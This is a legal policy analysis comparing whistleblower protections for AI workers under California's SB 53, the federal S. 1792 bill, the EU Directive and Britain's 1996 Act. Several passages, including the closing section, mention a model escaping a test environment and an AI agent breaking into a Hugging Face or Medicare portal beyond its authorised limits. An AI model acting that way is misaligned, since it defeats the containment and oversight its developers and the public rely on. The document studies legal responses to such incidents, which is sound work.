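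Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

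The London researcher's email to the head of safety got no reply, and the 1996 Act gives her no right to one. If she had used this channel in California, she should have heard back within a month. The quarterly reports could also give directors the kind of information Helen Toner said OpenAI's board lacked.

LawAI identifies several weaknesses in the channel. The Act does not define a "reasonable" channel, so a company might put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of it. Nothing expressly stops the company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if few people can use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Somebody who makes an honest report on weak grounds could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

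Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing once a year. Developers may not use a contract or company policy to prevent a protected disclosure.

### The remedy for retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can go to court. She has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If a company moved the researcher off her project and said it was reorganising the team, it would need strong evidence that the reorganisation would have removed her anyway. A dismissed employee in Britain has to show that whistleblowing was the only or main reason for her dismissal, which is much harder than showing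 that it contributed.

The court may order the company to pay a successful employee's reasonable legal fees. An employee can also ask for a temporary order against the retaliation while her case continues. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

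According to LawAI, the state's maximum penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. The employee's own lawsuit is more likely to deter the company, since she could win damages and an injunction.

### Criticism of SB 53

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's definition of a covered employee as narrow and unprecedented, and objects that the law lacks a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. Khalid's (2026) radio item, *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports that internet freedom advocates argue the final law is too watered down to protect AI whistleblowers effectively.

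These criticisms are only partly right, because section 1102.5 still applies. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations, including violations of SB 53 itself. LawAI therefore concludes that any employee can report a developer for breaching its framework, failing to report an incident or misleading the public. It also thinks the definition of a covered employee includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety. Information security staff might qualify too, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident.

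This reply does not help everyone who learns of a danger that breaks no law. Suppose a software engineer who does no safety work sees test results showing that a new model gives expert help with making a nerve agent. If the company has followed its framework and reported everything it had to, there may be no violation for her to report. SB 53 would protect her only if a court accepted that she was a covered employee, and she would have to decide whether to speak up before knowing if it would.

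LawAI sees one advantage in limiting this protection to safety staff, who are best placed to assess the risks and so likely to make better-informed reports. That is true, but the reasonable cause requirement already deals with poorly informed reports. If the engineer has read and understood the test results, it is hard to see what the public gains by leaving her unprotected.

### The federal bill

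US federal law protects whistleblowers in particular industries. LawAI cites railway workers who report safety violations and employees of food companies. No equivalent law covers AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors.

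The US Senate bill would cover far more people than SB 53. It includes current and former employees and independent contractors, and sets no minimum for an employer's revenue or the computing power it uses. The bill could protect a contractor who tests frontier models or an employee of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. It excludes common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors.

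Under the bill, a worker could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either of the following:

- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. The definition would cover weak protection around model weights, even if nobody had yet stolen them. A reasonable belief would be enough, as under the 1996 Act.

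The bioweapon example clearly fits the definition of an AI violation, because the company knew of a specific danger and released the model anyway. Whether the missing test fits is less certain. The researcher would have to argue that failing to test was an inappropriate response to a substantial and specific danger, and the company could reply that nobody had shown that such a danger existed.

The hypothetical employee who warned the government before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face would also face some uncertainty under the bill. Its definition of a security vulnerability concerns people acquiring AI technology rather than a model escaping from a test environment. She would probably have to argue that the weak test set-up was itself a danger to public safety or national security.

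Under the bill, workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or a member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but they would not have to report internally first. The bill does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public.

### Complaints, remedies and waivers under S. 1792

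Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill adopts the procedure and burden of proof from an existing statute for aviation whistleblowers. Under that statute, as under SB 53, the worker has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation, and the employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

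Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year period for bringing a claim. That period applies to court cases, but a worker must first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The aviation statute allows only 90 days for such a complaint. If the same limit applied, as the bill's wording suggests, a worker who waited a year would be too late to file the complaint.

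A worker who won her case under the bill would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, and twice her lost pay, with interest. The employer would also have to compensate her for other losses, including legal costs and expert witness fees. According to Legal 500, the bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

No contract or company policy could waive these rights. The US Senate bill expressly applies this rule to agreements that require arbitration or mediation before a worker can seek relief. A company could still use an ordinary confidentiality agreement to protect its trade secrets, but not to take away a worker's right to complain of retaliation.

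The bill would do little to make anyone act on the danger an employee reports. It would not require employers to set up a reporting channel or answer concerns, nor would it require the agency that receives a report to investigate it. The Labor Department would investigate the retaliation, but the bill would give it no power to examine the model.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chair in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

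In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. The attempt failed, since the bill was still pending when Legal 500 reported on it on 5 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

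The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress and seem keen to investigate AI companies. This could help the bill, which already has Democratic sponsors, but whistleblowing may not be a priority. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the protection in the current proposals before passing any of them.

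A separate federal proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of the proposal's authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress replaced all of SB 53 without enacting anything like S. 1792, safety staff in California could lose their right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law and have to rely on section 1102.5 again.

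### Illinois and New York

Some states already protect employees in any industry who report dangers that break no law. In Illinois, an employee is protected if she believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. LawAI contrasts this with the much stricter definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. An Illinois employee who found that a model gave excellent instructions for making conventional explosives would probably be protected if she reported it, without having to estimate how many people could die.

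New York's general whistleblower law is also broader than California's. It protects contractors as well as employees and covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough.

Both states also have frontier safety laws, including New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. An employee who reported a breach of one of these laws could seek protection under the state's general whistleblower statute, even if the frontier law had no whistleblower section of its own. Other employers in these states already operate under a much lower threshold than 50 casualties, which weakens the argument that AI companies need that special threshold.

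### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It protects current and former employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members (including non-executive directors), volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of their connection with the whistleblower. LawAI notes that California's SB 53 does not protect relatives, which could discourage whistleblowing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

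The Directive is more restrictive about what people can report. It covers breaches of EU law in particular areas, such as product safety and data protection. People can also report breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule without technically breaking it. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, extends the Directive to infringements of that Act. Before then, an AI worker had to show that her report fell within an area the Directive already covered. A report about a dangerous model might have been protected if it also concerned data protection, for example, but not on the basis of the danger alone. On the same day, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by fining companies. Those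 rules had applied since August 2025.

These rules would help the researcher considerably if she worked in Dublin. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, and assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that sold such a model in the EU without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon may well have broken the Act. The researcher would have a good argument even if the company had never publicly promised to run the test.

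### Reporting and remedies in the EU

Private companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what they are doing about it within three months of that acknowledgement. Workers can also report directly to an outside authority.

For general-purpose models, that authority is the European Commission's AI Office. In November 2025 the Commission opened an online reporting tool for the AI Office, which uses encryption and lets people remain anonymous while they answer follow-up questions and receive updates. Article 87 took effect about eight months later, and until then anyone who used the tool had to rely on the Directive's older categories for protection.

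Workers who go public can also be protected, but the conditions are stricter. The Directive protects a public disclosure if the worker has already reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. It can also protect her if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. SB 53 has no similar rule for emergencies.

If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had good reasons for what it did. Member states must provide full compensation and interim relief, but the details vary by country. A contract cannot waive these rights.

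The Directive does not protect a worker in London. She could still report to the AI Office, but it is not a UK regulator, so she would probably have to meet the 1996 Act's stricter conditions for telling an outsider.

### Concerns that breach no EU law

The Directive does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU rule, so they have to rely on national law. French law also covers threats to the public interest, and Irish law, like the 1996 Act, covers dangers to any individual's health or safety. In a country that did only what the Directive required, that person might have no protection.

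This is less of a problem for the most powerful models, because the AI Act imposes broad duties to assess and reduce their serious risks. A company that finds a grave danger and does nothing about it has probably broken one of those duties. The gap is larger for less powerful models that are not subject to them. It may also affect models that a company is still testing or uses only internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face, since the Act mainly applies once a company has put a model on the market. California's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this difficulty because it covers the development and storage of a model as well as its release.

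### The laws side by side

The table compares the main US and EU laws with the 1996 Act. S. 1792 is still a bill, so workers do not yet have the rights listed in its row.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive it | What employers must do | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Government and law enforcement agencies; managers; colleagues able to investigate | Adopt no rules that prevent reports | Damages and injunctions |
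| California, SB 53 | Frontier company employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, even if lawful; violations of SB 53's safety rules | Attorney general; federal authorities; managers; covered colleagues able to investigate | Tell staff their rights; large developers must also provide an anonymous channel with monthly updates | Court claim, injunction and possible legal fees; a heavy burden of proof on the employer |
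| US, S. 1792 (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; poor responses to specific dangers; security vulnerabilities | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; managers and colleagues able to act | No duty to set up a channel or investigate | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| EU Directive with Article 87 | Employees, contractors, board members, shareholders and others, plus connected colleagues and relatives | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Employer; authorities, including the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Provide a channel if they have 50 or more workers; respond within set times | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer must justify its actions |
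| Great Britain, 1996 Act | Employees and other workers, but few self-employed people | Listed wrongs, including breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health or safety | Employer; prescribed persons; others on stricter conditions | No general duty to have a policy or investigate | Tribunal compensation, with no cap for dismissal; interim relief for dismissed employees |

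## Who should be protected

The London researcher meets the 1996 Act's first requirement because she is an employee. Many others who could see the same evidence work for another company or for themselves. A frontier AI company may bring in agency engineers, pay freelancers to attack the model, give an outside organisation early access for testing, and use a supplier whose staff rate the model's answers. Its directors may see a summary of the results. Any of these people could notice that nobody ran the biological weapons test, but their protection depends mostly on their contracts.

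### Employees and suppliers' staff

Section 230 of the Act defines an employee as someone who works under a contract of employment, whatever their job. A receptionist who happened to see test logs would therefore have the same rights as a researcher. If the reported danger doesn't involve a breach of the law, SB 53 protects only staff responsible for certain risks.

Section 43K(1)(a) covers agency workers if someone else substantially determined their terms. It is less clear whom they can sue. The main case, *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust UKEAT/0354/15/JOJ* (Employment Cases Update, 2016), concerned a nurse whose agency had placed her at a centre for victims of sexual assault. The trust, which ran the centre, had given her a second, "honorary" contract that named her supervisor and let the trust end the arrangement. She lost her placement and claimed that the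 trust had punished her for raising concerns.

The tribunal struck out her claim because the agency had set most of her terms. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed and ordered a new hearing. It held that the agency and the trust could both be her employer, even if the trust had set fewer of her terms than the agency had. Her employment contract with the agency did not prevent a claim against the trust.

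The ruling could help data workers, who write example answers for a model or judge the ones it gives. A data worker in Leeds employed by a supplier can claim against the supplier if it retaliates. To claim against the AI company as well, she would have to show that the supplier provided her to work for that company and that the company substantially determined her terms. She might succeed if the company set her hours and decided who stayed on the project. If the supplier only sold the company finished batches of data, she would probably fail.

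### Contractors

A person who works for herself can still be a "worker" under section 230(3) if she agrees to do the work personally and the company is not just a client or customer of her business. This line is hard to draw. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, lists freelancers as protected but excludes the "genuinely self-employed".

Some contracts let a freelancer send a substitute, which can mean she has not agreed to do the work personally. Section 43K, *Extension of meaning of “worker” etc. for Part IVA* (2014), drops the personal work requirement for whistleblowing, but only if the work is done somewhere the company does not control. A freelance red-teamer with a substitution clause might therefore be protected if she works at home but not if she works in the company's office.

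The government's separate consultation on employment status could remove this anomaly. National Law Review reports a proposal that a right to send a substitute should not, by itself, prevent someone from being a worker. But a freelancer who runs a real business with several clients would still not count as a worker.

People who work through a personal company can still qualify for protection in some cases. In Keppel Seghers v Hinds (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that section 43K could protect a health and safety adviser who supplied his services through his own company and an agency.

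### Non-executive directors

Non-executive directors supervise a company without running it day to day. They hold an office, usually without an employment contract, so the Act probably does not cover most of them. A director who had agreed to do specified work personally for a fee could argue that she was a worker, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk. If she told a regulator about the missing test and the shareholders then voted her off the board, she might have no whistleblowing claim.

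Protect, the UK's main whistleblowing charity, lists several other people with unusual positions who had to go to court to establish their rights. A partner in a law firm took her case to the Supreme Court in Bates van Winkelhof v Clyde & Co (2014), and a junior doctor, Chris Day, took his to the Court of Appeal. In Gilham v Ministry of Justice (2019), the Supreme Court held that excluding judges from whistleblower protection breached their human rights, and interpreted the Act to include them.

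Directors can use Gilham to argue for protection, since judges are also office-holders. The closest comparison is probably with charity trustees, who oversee an organisation in much the same way. According to Protect, the Employment Appeal Tribunal found a strong argument in MacLennan v British Psychological Society (2024) that a trustee's position resembles an occupation. In May, Dearden told Parliament that the government's view is still that the Act does not protect trustees (*Charities*, 2026).

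### Former staff and job applicants

In Woodward v Abbey National (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a former employee could claim for retaliation that took place after she left, such as the refusal of a reference. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in Onyango v Berkeley (2013) that the disclosure itself can also come after the employee leaves. A researcher who resigns and then reports the missing test can therefore still claim if her old company retaliates.

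She has no such claim against the next company she applies to, unless it is an NHS employer. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in April 2025 in Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council. McCombie and Simpson (2025), barristers who acted for the council, explain that Ms Sullivan had applied for two council jobs and got neither. She then wrote to her MP to complain about her interviews and about a charity whose trustees included one of the interviewers. The council investigated, found nothing wrong and refused her an appeal. She claimed this refusal was retaliation for the letter.

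She accepted that she was not a worker, but argued that the Act unlawfully discriminated against job applicants in their freedom of expression. The court held that her position was not comparable to a worker's, because she had no job and no employer. It also held that her position was not comparable to an NHS applicant's. Parliament had protected NHS applicants after a review found that the health service's treatment of whistleblowers put patients at risk, and it was entitled to address that problem without extending the same protection to every other sector.

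The court also deferred to Parliament on whether the difference in treatment was justified. Being a job applicant is not a characteristic like sex or race, for which a court would demand weighty reasons to justify different treatment. The legislation was fairly recent, and Parliament had considered whether to protect applicants. Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal issues important guidance on Article 14 ECHR challenges* (2025) adds more generally that employment legislation always has to draw lines between groups, and that courts should give weight to where Parliament draws them. The judges said they could not have interpreted the Act to cover applicants anyway without going against one of its basic features.

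Sullivan's was a weak test case because her disclosure concerned the charity and had nothing to do with her job applications. She would have lost on that ground alone. But the court's reasoning applies equally to an applicant whom a company rejects for reporting her last employer. Protect says its advice line has heard from whistleblowers who could not find work in their profession again. It also notes that the NHS rule covers applicants for finance and administrative jobs that involve no patient care, which makes it harder to defend excluding everyone else.

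The gap is especially serious in frontier AI, where few companies offer comparable jobs. It also produces an odd result, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in BP v Elstone (2010) that a worker can claim against a new employer that punishes him for a disclosure made in an earlier job. A frontier company can therefore lawfully reject a researcher over an earlier report, but cannot lawfully demote her for the same report if it learns of it a month after she starts.

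### The four factors and the independent tester

The 2026 consultation proposes four factors for deciding whether to protect another group, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026):

- how likely the person is to encounter wrongdoing;
- how important it is to the public that she discloses it;
- how vulnerable she is to retaliation, including damage to her livelihood or reputation;
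- whether she has other protections or ways to report.

The government's initial view is that volunteers may not meet these criteria, while some self-employed people have a stronger case.

Suppose a specialist in Bristol runs her own business testing models for biological risks. A frontier company gives her six weeks' access before a release. She finds that the model gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and the company releases it anyway. She tells a regulator, and the company ends her access and gives its next contract to someone else.

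People whom an AI company pays to look for dangers in its models are very likely to encounter wrongdoing, since they will know if the company ignores what they find. Their disclosures would also be important, because few outsiders can test a model before its release.

An AI company cannot dismiss an external tester who is not its employee, but it can do her comparable harm by not renewing her contract. The harm depends on how much she needs the client. A university professor who does one test a year would lose little. A tester who relies on the company for most of her work could lose most of her income, and without access to the newest models she would soon have less to offer other clients. Other companies might also hesitate to hire a tester who has reported a client.

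She has few other protections. A company that simply declines to renew her contract has probably not broken it. The Act cancels secrecy clauses only in agreements between workers and their employers, so hers would stay in force. She could try to negotiate a clause against retaliation, but a small business that needs access to the model has little bargaining power.

On these factors she has at least as strong a case as many employees do. The best objection is that reporting bad results is her job. If every critical test report could support a whistleblowing claim, a company might worry about replacing any tester who had written one, and might stop hiring outsiders. This is a real drawback, though employers already face it with their own safety staff. She would still have to prove that the company dropped her because of the disclosure.

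Ministers could protect self-employed testers without a new Act of Parliament. Section 43K(4) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 lets them add groups to the definition of a worker by order, and they used this power in 2015 to add student nurses and midwives. But an order that covered only self-employed individuals would miss the staff of larger testing organisations. These staff can already claim if their employer punishes them, but they usually have no claim if the AI company cuts off the whole organisation's access. Neither does the organisation, because only an individual can be a worker. The reform would have to make the AI company liable for such retaliation.

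### Working across borders

Since 1999 the Act has had no general rule on work outside Great Britain, so the courts have developed one. In Lawson v Serco (2006), the House of Lords held that employees can normally claim unfair dismissal only if they are working in Great Britain when they are dismissed. In Ravat v Halliburton (2012), the Supreme Court set a broader test, which asks whether the employment is connected strongly enough with Great Britain and its employment law that Parliament would have wanted the tribunal to hear the claim. The Court of Appeal applied this test to whistleblowing later that year, at an earlier stage of Bates van Winkelhof. It held that the partner's connection was strong enough because, although she worked mainly in Tanzania, she also worked in London for an English firm.

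A researcher who works in London for a US parent company should therefore have little difficulty bringing a claim. Section 204 of the Act makes it irrelevant whether Californian law governs her contract. The Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982 also lets an employee sue a foreign employer in the part of the UK where she usually works, even if her contract says disputes must go to a Californian court. She should also be able to claim if she works from home in Manchester for a company with no British office, although she might struggle to collect an award if the company has no assets in the UK.

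She could have more trouble suing the Californian manager who ordered her removal. In Foreign and Commonwealth Office v Bamieh (2019), the Court of Appeal refused to let a prosecutor seconded to Kosovo bring whistleblowing claims against colleagues who were also working there. Her claim against the company would be safer.

Remote workers abroad need a stronger connection with Britain to qualify for protection. In Lodge v Dignity and Choice in Dying (2014), a charity's head of finance moved from London to Australia and kept doing her job from there. The Employment Appeal Tribunal let her bring a claim because she was still working for the charity's British operation. A frontier researcher who moved to Lisbon but stayed in her London team could make the same argument. Someone hired locally by a Portuguese subsidiary would have a much weaker case, and a data worker in Nairobi who rated answers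 for a London laboratory would probably have none.

### How far protection should go

Protect wants the law to cover anyone in a work-related context who might see harm and should speak up. Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) observes that this would bring Britain closer to the EU Directive's wider coverage. An even broader law would protect anyone who reports in the public interest, including a customer or hobbyist who finds a dangerous flaw. Grant Thornton's review lists suggestions both to take whistleblowing out of employment law altogether and to limit any extension.

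The main argument for dropping the employment link is that a warning is just as useful whoever gives it. The link also forces people to work out their legal status before they speak. The partner, the doctor and the judge all won their arguments about their legal status, but only after years of litigation that few people could afford.

Ministers have been wary of going further. In 2025 the employment rights minister, Justin Madders, rejected an amendment that would have covered contractors and job applicants, warning of "the plethora of unintended consequences and knock-on effects". Protect doubts that there would be a flood of claims. By July a minister had acknowledged the calls to cover self-employed people and non-executive directors, but noted that the self-employed lack many other employment rights (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

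The strongest reason to keep some link is that the Act works by restraining an employer's power over a worker. A company has no comparable power over a hobbyist. It might sue her or ban her account, but the law of confidentiality and defamation should protect her from lawsuits, and an employment tribunal could do little for her.

This reasoning does not justify excluding testers or job applicants, because a company can seriously harm both. Grant Thornton's list includes a suggestion to replace "employer" in the Act with "relevant person", which could make whoever controls the whistleblower's livelihood liable for retaliation. Protection would then require some kind of working relationship, but not a particular contract.

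A reform would need to work out the remedy for someone with no job to lose, but there are precedents. Tribunals already compensate rejected applicants in discrimination cases, and can do so for NHS applicants turned down because of whistleblowing. They could estimate the chance that the researcher would have got the job and what it would have paid. A tester's losses are harder to calculate, since nobody promised her another contract, but the tribunal could start from her past work for the company. The EU Directive treats cancelling a services contract early as retaliation.

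A tribunal could order the company to restore a tester's access to the model, but the company could then make her work almost useless by giving her an older model or answering her questions slowly. Compensation is probably more realistic, although it would not restore her access. It could perhaps come with a penalty large enough to discourage the company from paying to get rid of its critics.

Criminal law offers another option. According to HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), the proposed Serious Fraud Office reward scheme would be open to people in any country, whether or not they are workers, and the government suggests making it an offence to harass or intimidate whistleblowers who use it. A similar offence for reports about AI could protect the hobbyist from threats. It would do less for the tester, because a company can decline to renew her contract without harassing her.

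## What a worker should be able to report

Extending protection to testers and job applicants would achieve little if the dangers they find are not on the 1996 Act's list of wrongs. The government's consultation asks whether that list is wide enough for increasingly capable AI. According to Withers, the consultation mentions risks to public safety, national security, and the security and resilience of critical infrastructure. None of those phrases is on the list. The nearest category is danger to health or safety, so protection would depend largely on how a tribunal read that category.

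### Danger to health or safety

This category covers information tending to show that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely ...". The worker does not have to identify a victim. For example, someone who reports that a bus company has stopped checking its brakes cannot know which passengers are in danger. A worker who reports a dangerous AI model should not have to identify the people it might harm either. Protect notes that in the Sullivan case the Court of Appeal included the disclosure of "threats to health and safety" in the law's purpose, which supports a broad reading.

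The danger does not have to be large either. In Fincham v HM Prison Service (2002), an employee told her managers that she was under pressure and stress, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal thought this clearly indicated a danger to her health.

Workers who report improbable dangers are harder to protect. In Kraus v Penna, a consultant had warned that a company's redundancy plans could break employment law. He lost partly because "likely" was taken to mean more probable than not, and "could" described only a possibility. The government's own AI experts describe the risks of AI in similar terms. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes a letter that AISI sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026. AISI wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that it remained "highly uncertain"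 about this. A frontier AI researcher who wrote the same thing to a regulator might fail the Kraus test.

She would have some good answers. "Likely" applies only to future danger, so if the model is already on sale, she can say that it is endangering people now. Before the release, she would arguably need to believe only that the release is likely, not that an attack is. She could also argue that Kraus is too strict. In SCA Packaging v Boyle (2009), the House of Lords held that "likely" in disability discrimination law means that something "could well happen". A tribunal would not have to apply that meaning to whistleblowing, but the case shows that the word does not always mean more probable than not.

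These arguments still leave open how improbable a harm can be before it stops being a danger. Suppose a model raises the chance of a biological attack in any one year from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people. On average the model would cause 100 deaths a year, which is far worse than most workplace hazards, but in almost every year there would be no attack. A tribunal would see a grave danger if it multiplied the probability by the number of deaths, but might see none if it looked only at the probability. The Act does not settle which approach is right, so it protects workers who report an ordinary hazard, such as a loose handrail, more clearly than those who report a small chance of mass deaths.

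### Breaking a voluntary safety commitment

A worker who cannot show a danger may try the legal obligation category instead, but most British promises about AI safety are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish plans for assessing and managing severe risks. Nothing in that document makes it unlawful to break the promise. The government has continued to seek voluntary cooperation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. A company could refuse without breaking any law.

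The leading case is unhelpful to a worker who reports that her employer has broken its own safety framework. In Eiger Securities v Korshunova (2016), a broker complained that a senior colleague had used her login to chat to clients without saying who he was. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that conduct can be immoral, undesirable or contrary to guidance without breaching a legal obligation, and that the worker must have more in mind than a belief that the conduct was wrong. An employer would argue that its safety framework is guidance that it wrote for itself and can rewrite at any time.

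A promise can become binding if the company repeats it in a contract, including an employment contract. In Parkins v Sodexho (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a duty in the worker's employment contract was a legal obligation. If a frontier company's employment contracts required it to follow its safety framework when giving staff work, a researcher could rely on that duty, but few companies are likely to draft their contracts this way.

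A researcher may have a stronger argument under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 3 requires employers, as far as is reasonably practicable, to run their business without exposing the public to health or safety risks. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only a possibility of danger, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. The researcher could argue that selling a model without running a planned test for biological weapons risks exposes the public to such a risk, and that the test was obviously practicable because the company had said it would run it.

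The company would reply that Parliament wrote section 3 for physical hazards such as machinery and chemicals, and there is no obvious precedent for applying it to what an AI model tells its users. That may well be right, but the researcher might not need to win the point. In Babula v Waltham Forest College (2007), a lecturer had reported what he believed was a crime, but the facts he gave did not amount to that crime. The Court of Appeal held that the Act could still protect him, because a reasonable belief can be mistaken about the law as well as the facts. A researcher would be in a fairly strong position if she had taken advice on section 3 before reporting, but she could hardly say she believed the company had broken it if she had never heard of it.

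This is an odd way to decide whether the law protects a warning about biological weapons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many existing laws may apply to AI, but called the overall legal landscape "patchy and confused". A safety researcher should not have to work out which of those laws apply before she reports a concern.

One solution would be to protect anyone who reports that a company has broken its own published safety policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised a similar idea in a draft policy report for California. They argued that it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since staff at a company that made no promises would have nothing to report. This is a convincing objection to making a broken promise a condition of protection, but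 a broken promise is still useful as evidence because it shows that the company once thought the precaution was needed.

Parliament could avoid much of this by making the promises compulsory. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee wants a bill that would require companies to have independently scrutinised safety assessments before they deploy high-risk systems, and to report incidents and near misses. A company that skipped a required assessment would then breach a legal obligation, and the 1996 Act would protect a worker who reported the breach, without any change to the Act's list. The list would still need another category for dangers that lawmakers had not foreseen.

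### Five concerns under the current list

It remains uncertain whether the law would protect a report about the skipped biological weapons test. The London researcher's best argument combines the danger category with section 3, since both can apply without proof that the model is harmful. The company would still say that a gap in its records is not evidence of danger, and its reply would be stronger if it had run ten other tests and found no problem.

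A false public claim about safety is easier to fit into the Act. Suppose a company advertises that outside experts tested its model for dangerous capabilities when none did. Knowingly making that claim to win customers could be fraud. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans false or misleading information that is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. An employee who had seen the advertisement, and had seen that the records contained no such tests, would have a good case. Her case would be weaker if the company had made the claim in a policy paper that customers were unlikely to read, or had said only that it takes safety seriously, which is too vague to be false.

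Poor protection of model weights is one of the most important things a worker could report, but the list covers it badly because the company is the victim of any theft and no general British law sets a security standard for model weights. The worker's best argument is that the theft would be a crime. In Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the wrongdoer can be someone other than the employer, so a report about a likely theft can qualify. If the model can reproduce personal data from its training, the company may also be breaching its data protection duties. But unless the worker has evidence of actual attempts, she will struggle to show that a theft is more likely than not. She would often have to wait until a break-in was close before she could be confident of protection, even though her report is meant to prevent one.

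The Medicare breach in Australia shows the problem with reporting AI agents that act outside their authorised limits. If a human employee had hacked into the portal, a colleague who reported it would clearly have been reporting a crime. But the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. The agent was not a person, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. A worker might still reasonably believe that an offence had occurred, or a breach of data protection law if the agent had copied personal records. An agent that altered hospital prescriptions would obviously endanger patients. But if an agent only got out of a test environment and looked around, there might be no listed wrong to report, even though many safety researchers would regard the escape as the most serious fact of all.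 Loss of control is not on the list, and companies have no general duty to report it.

A model that tests show could help somebody make a biological weapon fits best, under the danger category. The company would mainly argue that the model adds little to what a determined person could find elsewhere, or that its safeguards block the dangerous answers. Both arguments are about the size of the danger, and an employee who had seen the test results could reasonably disagree. Her position would be less certain if the company had never released the model, because the public would then be in danger only if somebody stole the weights, misused the model from inside the company or released it later.

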